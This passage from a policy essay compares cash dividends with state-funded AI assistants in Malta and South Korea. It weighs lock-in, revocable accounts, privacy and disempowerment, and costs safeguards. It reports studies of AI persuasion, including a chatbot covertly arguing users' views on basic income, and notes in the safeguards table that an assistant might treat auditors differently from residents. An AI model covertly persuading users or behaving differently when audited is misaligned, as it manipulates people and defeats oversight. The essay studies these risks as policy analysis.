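The trial has to include the people hardest to reach. Even if 97% of a country's payments arrive, most of its homeless residents might not receive theirs, and a random sample of names from the register might miss them altogether. Charities and village health workers could recruit a few hundred people without bank accounts, fixed addresses or identity papers for a separate trial.

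Some failures are cheap to fix, and residents need not lose any money to a delay if it is kept in a reserve. A trial payment of $20 to 10,000 people costs $200,000, and if 8% of them don't receive it, the ministry can find out why before it sends the other $2.4 billion. A failed appeals process is more serious, because it takes time to hire and train people who are willing to overrule a computer. Until they are in place, the government can let AI draft decisions or approve claims, but a person should make any decision to refuse, reduce or reclaim a benefit.

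## Preventing control from concentrating

A resident who receives $20 in cash can spend it without asking anyone. If she receives an AI account instead, she depends on the company that runs it and the government that pays for it, and either can change the benefit after she comes to rely on it.

| Form | Who can cut or withdraw it | Who can steer how people use it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash dividend | Parliament, through the budget | Nobody, once the money arrives |
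| Public AI access | The supplier at any time, and the government at renewal | The supplier, and the government through its contract |
| Compute entitlement | Parliament, and whoever runs the chips | The operator, though less so if residents can run any model |
| AI-enabled public service | The government, and the supplier at renewal | Both |
| Public wealth fund | Parliament, and companies that stop paying dividends | Nobody, once the money arrives |

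### When the free period ends

When Malta's free year ends, the supplier sets the price and the government decides whether to keep paying it. According to Expatax, residents who return to the free version keep their old conversations. This gives them a reason to stay with the same company.

Governments can become dependent in the same way. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* announced in September 2026 that US federal, state and local governments would pay half price for usage and no licence fee, which is normally $15 per user a month. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California* that California agencies got similar terms for ChatGPT in December, months after a deal for Anthropic's Claude. A state with 100,000 users saves $18 million a year in licence fees. If the discounts ended, it would have to pay those fees and twice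 as much for usage. Because California has deals with both companies, it can at least threaten to move its staff from one to the other.

In South Korea, the government pays for the chips, but three company groups will have the users. *전화·포털·카톡 ‘AI비서’ 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건* (최 and 윤, 2026) lists among the unsolved problems how to keep the AI service free after state support ends. At that point the companies could charge, show advertisements or close the service, and the government would be under pressure to keep paying.

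A resident can replace a chatbot in an afternoon, but leaving a supplier is much harder once its agent has her medical history, books her trains and files her forms. Experts quoted by Financial News worry that each Korean assistant could end up working only with the companies in its own group.

### Closed accounts and changed models

Malta's subscription gives residents few rights. The terms from the Malta Digital Innovation Authority describe the licence as "personal, revocable" and non-transferable. A supplier sometimes has good reason to close an account, such as fraud, but it will also make mistakes. If it wrongly closed one account in 1,000, then 5,000 of 5 million users would lose their benefit. People who lose a welfare payment can usually appeal to a tribunal, while a software company's customers normally have to appeal to the company. A government that knows which account belongs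 to whom could also abuse this power by asking the supplier to cut off its critics.

The supplier also decides how the model behaves. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A company can cause this kind of change without telling users by editing the hidden instructions its chatbot receives. Governments also have some influence over models, as Korea's quotas for domestic models show.

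Some models may not be available to the public at all. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it was unusually good at hacking, and asked them to use it to secure their software. Two months later, it released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The delay gave defenders time to fix weaknesses, but a private company decided who got access first. A resident given $240 in cash could not have bought access. A government that negotiates for "the best available model" should therefore specify who it must be available to.

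### Could a public assistant change people's politics?

AI can be very persuasive when people agree to argue with it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how far AI models and people could change participants' views on British policy issues. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more.

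AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Participants were also poor at telling true claims from false ones.

In a separate experiment, AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again after five to ten months.

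These participants had agreed to talk with someone trying to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot tries to persuade people without telling them. They built their own chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's version argued against each user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary version, then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

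| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly basic income | 1 point | 21 points |
| Range consistent with the data | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income and did so in only about 3.4% of conversations. Forty percent of its users never saw the message, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage economic discussion. Those who saw it more often were no more persuaded, perhaps because a passing mention is weaker than a sustained argument. Users also rated the covert version as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

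For a country with 5 million users, a 1-point shift would mean 50,000 people changing their minds, which could decide a close election. But the true effect could be zero, and Velez and colleagues expect less movement on issues where people already have firm views. However, they gave their chatbot deliberately restrained instructions and did not change its training, so a determined company might persuade more people.

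The greater risk may come when users raise politics themselves, because an assistant can then argue at length without seeming out of place. Such conversations are uncommon. In one week of September 2026, elections or voting came up in 0.51% of American conversations with Claude, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. At those rates, if 5 million residents each had ten conversations a week, 255,000 of those conversations would involve elections or voting, and about 5,000 would include a request for a voting recommendation.

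Both the supplier and the government could use this influence. An AI company benefits if voters keep funding free subscriptions, and a ruling party wants to stay in power. A company that pushes its views risks losing customers, but that risk restrains it less when the state is paying and residents have no alternative. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers can gain influence even when all users have equal access, because they decide which positions their models will argue for.

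### Who can use the conversations

OpenAI may use conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts, including Plus, to improve its models unless the user opts out, according to iNews24. The public can't check whether Malta's secret agreement sets stricter terms. The minister responsible says the agreement is commercially sensitive, though he has offered to show it to an opposition MP in confidence, Illum reports.

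Korea's assistants will handle more sensitive information. SK Telecom plans to help users obtain 83 kinds of official certificate and to give health advice based on their medical records. In late November, less than three weeks before the launch, the agency overseeing the project was still discussing privacy and safety measures with the companies, according to 최 and 윤. There was also no common rule on how much government data the private operators could access, or whether the company or the public agency would be responsible if an assistant filed the wrong form.

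Song Kyung-hee, who chairs Korea's privacy regulator, argues that asking users for consent once is not enough. In remarks that Financial News quotes, she said organisations must keep checking how an AI system uses the authority people give it, and be able to prove that it does so properly. A log showing residents which records an agent opened, and why, would help.

Moving the service onto government computers would reduce the supplier's power but increase the state's. People ask chatbots about debts, illnesses and quarrels with officials, and a tax office or the police might want to read those conversations. A cash dividend would reveal less about people, because a bank can see what they buy with it but not what they worry about.

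### Whether cash would last if work disappeared

Cash avoids these problems, but it depends on owners the state can tax and politicians willing to keep paying. Some writers doubt that either condition will last if AI does nearly all the work.

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI with oil. A government that lives on oil revenue has little financial reason to educate its citizens or keep them healthy, because it doesn't need their taxes or labour. Norway is an exception, but it already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect on states and companies, because powerful people lose their incentive to invest in everyone else once machines produce the wealth. Part of their solution is to give as many people as possible AI that they control themselves. This supports giving AI in kind, though a subscription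 that a company can cancel gives people little control.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a slower danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to work, buy things, staff offices and obey laws. As AI takes over these roles, that need weakens, even if no AI system tries to seize power. Changes in one area also make the others worse. For example, companies that depend less on workers can use their wealth to win laws that favour them. Nobody has to intend the overall result, because each company or ministry may have a good reason to replace its own staff.

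Trammell and Ho think that this kind of worry may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already support many people who do not work. They explain how such support could continue even if only the rich had economic power. Each rich person would keep paying taxes because the others' taxes would fund courts to punish evaders and make them pay. But they add that a shock or a new bargain among the wealthy could upset this arrangement.

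Existing evidence can't settle whether payments would last if few people's work had any value, because today's transfers come from countries where most adults work and vote. Some Gulf monarchies have used oil revenue to support their citizens generously for decades, which shows that payments can last without much need for citizens' labour. But those citizens have little power to object if the ruler changes his mind.

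This is a weak reason to prefer free AI to cash, because the government would pay for both from the same revenue. If it can no longer tax AI companies, it can't buy subscriptions either. Owning shares or chips offers more protection, because the income doesn't depend on a new vote in parliament each year. But owners still need courts and police that will enforce their property rights.

If the danger is real, a country should act while people's work still gives them bargaining power. It could pay part of its windfall in cash and put the rest in a fund. Saving $40 of the $240 per resident would put $400 million a year into assets, or $4 billion over ten years before any returns. Paying out 4% of that each year would give each resident only $16, so a small fund would offer modest protection.

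### When the state owns companies it regulates

Owning shares gives a government a reason to protect the companies from its own rules. Suppose a safety law would reduce the value of the shares in the Sanders fund by 10%, cutting the yearly payment from about $1,030 to $927. Voters would notice the missing $103, but they might never notice the accident that the law prevented. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, similarly objects that OpenAI's proposed wealth fund would link social programmes to the success of the AI industry.

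Japan's tobacco industry is a warning against letting the same body regulate a company and hold shares in it. The finance ministry supervises the industry and holds the state's stake of more than a third in Japan Tobacco. Health campaigners have long blamed this arrangement for the country's relatively weak controls on smoking, though tobacco farmers and tax revenue also give the government reasons to regulate lightly.

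Public ownership could also improve safety. A large shareholder can question directors, vote against a reckless chief executive and accept lower profits in return for fewer accidents. A government is most likely to do these things if its citizens fear accidents more than they value the dividend.

The country of 10 million can avoid most of the conflict by investing abroad, as Norway's oil fund does. If AI shares made up a tenth of the fund, a 10% loss on them would reduce the fund's value by only 1%. The United States can't avoid the conflict so easily, because it regulates the companies whose shares it would own. It could give the fund independent managers and separate them from the safety regulator, but Congress would still feel the pressure from voters.

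### Are the companies looking for customers?

OpenAI would gain customers from a right to AI. Salvaggio calls its policy paper marketing presented as policy. He notes that its section on the right moves quickly from schools and libraries to public support for energy infrastructure, which the company needs. He says OpenAI also lobbied against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have created a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. However, the bill also contained many safety rules, and Salvaggio accepts that OpenAI may have objected to the details or to a state making such rules.

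Digital Watch's *AI industrial policy questions control over power, wealth and governance* warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. Large AI companies might help design standards that they can afford to meet but smaller competitors can't. The same could happen with a national assistant if the contract required features that only one company offered.

In announcing the Maltese programme, OpenAI again compares AI to electricity and adds that access matters only if people can use the tools to improve their lives. A company can believe this and also want the revenue. When governments connected remote villages, electricity companies profited and the villagers got electric light.

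A government can test a company's proposal by asking whether the company would still support the benefit if residents could spend it with a competitor. The government could offer a $60 voucher for any approved assistant, including one that runs on a public model. OpenAI's support for a wealth fund and higher taxes on capital is some evidence that it wants more than sales, although supporting these policies costs it far less than paying for them would.

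### Safeguards and what they cost

The illustrative costs below are for the country of 10 million and assume that it starts from a contract at $60 per resident, with 5 million people using the service.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | Cost per year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two suppliers | Price rises and sudden withdrawal | $60 million, if splitting the contract adds $6 per resident | Both may rely on the same model or chips |
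| Portable data | Lock-in | Small, if the first contract requires it | A thief with one password could download everything |
| Open-weight fallback | Withdrawal or a large price rise | $640,000 for ten chips | Lower quality, and a shortage could make it hard to rent more chips |
| Independent audit | Hidden changes and political bias | $2 million for a staff of 20 | The assistant may treat auditors differently from residents |
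| Legal guarantees | Wrongly closed accounts | $1.2 million for 25,000 hour-long appeals | A later parliament can repeal them |
| Right to take cash | Dependence on a service people dislike | $270 million, mostly paid to residents | Too generous an offer would drive away users |

The second supplier is a form of insurance. In the earlier example, the contract was worth $75 per resident, so a single supplier could try to raise its price from $60 to $75 at renewal. That would cost the country an extra $150 million a year. Paying $60 million for a second supplier that prevents this increase is worthwhile if the increase would otherwise have more than a 40% chance of happening.

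Moving between assistants can be quite simple. Velez and colleagues asked participants who already used AI to have their current assistant write a summary of their preferences for the new one to use. A government could require every supplier to provide such a summary and the full conversation history. Connections to public services also need a common standard, because otherwise residents who switch will lose the agent that files their forms.

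Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so no company can take it away. Apertus, the Swiss model, could give short answers to 720,000 people a day on ten chips at the speed assumed earlier. Serving 5 million people a day would take about 70 chips and cost $4.5 million a year. The country could keep ten chips running and sign an option to rent the rest, but it should test the switch once a year.

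Auditors can look for bias by asking an assistant the same questions every week and comparing its answers. Velez and colleagues expect outsiders to be able to detect covert persuasion because it has to appear in what a chatbot writes. But a simple test might miss it, because a chatbot can argue in different directions depending on each user's opinions, as theirs did in an experiment. Auditors therefore need accounts with different political histories and some conversations that real users have agreed to share.

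The right to take cash costs the most because half the residents in the example have no use for the subscription. If each of them takes $60 instead, the state pays them $300 million. The supplier would still need $570 million for the remaining 5 million accounts. The total rises from $600 million under the original contract to $870 million, so the dividend falls from $180 to $153 per resident. Non-users receive $213 in cash, $33 more than before, while users lose $27 each.

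The cash offered in place of the subscription must be less than $90, or people who value the subscription at $90 would take the cash too, and the price per remaining user would rise further. Offering $60 avoids this and still lets people who distrust the supplier decline the subscription. A drop in the number of subscribers would also be a sign to the government that the service had become worse.

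### How Malta and South Korea measure up

| Safeguard | Malta | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Residents choose between OpenAI and Microsoft | Three company groups, each using several models |
| Portable data | People keep their conversations if they stay with the same company | People will probably sign up for each service separately |
| A fallback | Free versions of the same chatbots | Models from several domestic companies |
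| Independent audit | The agreement is secret | The government planned its first check of the test versions behind closed doors |
| Legal guarantees | A revocable licence for 12 months | General duties under a national AI law; funding voted each year |
| Cash instead | Not offered | Not offered |

Korea has done more to avoid depending on one supplier. Its guidelines cap any single model at 50% of use, according to *SKT, Kakao, and KTCorporation to Simultaneously Launch 'AI for Everyone' Service* (Han and Shin, 2026). Malta's two suppliers are not fully independent of each other, because Microsoft has built much of its assistant on OpenAI's models.

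Korea could still end up with one dominant operator, because its plan to give popular services more computing power could help the leader pull further ahead. All three also depend on Nvidia's chips. Officials told Han and Shin that they are funding Korean alternatives separately, and KT reported good results when it tested one with domestic models. Until such chips can handle much of the computing, Korea will have reduced its dependence on foreign models more than on foreign hardware.

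Neither country has shown that outsiders can check its service. 김 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 16일 정부 첫 점검…SKT·KT·카카오가 꺼낸 승부수는*, reported the plan for the closed inspection in October. Korea has an AI safety institute and a law that sets duties for AI in sensitive areas such as health care and hiring. But *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* points out that the country still lacks the capacity to evaluate how these systems affect hiring, credit and public services.

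Malta's weaker protections matter less for now, because few residents have the subscription and those who do can manage without it. Korea's assistants will be harder to give up once people use them to claim benefits and see doctors. Malta could easily improve its position by publishing the terms on data, renewal and closed accounts, even if it keeps the price secret. Korea should settle who is responsible for mistakes before it lets agents file anything on a resident's behalf. It still has time, since the companies plan to start with chatbots and add most of the specialised agents in 2027.
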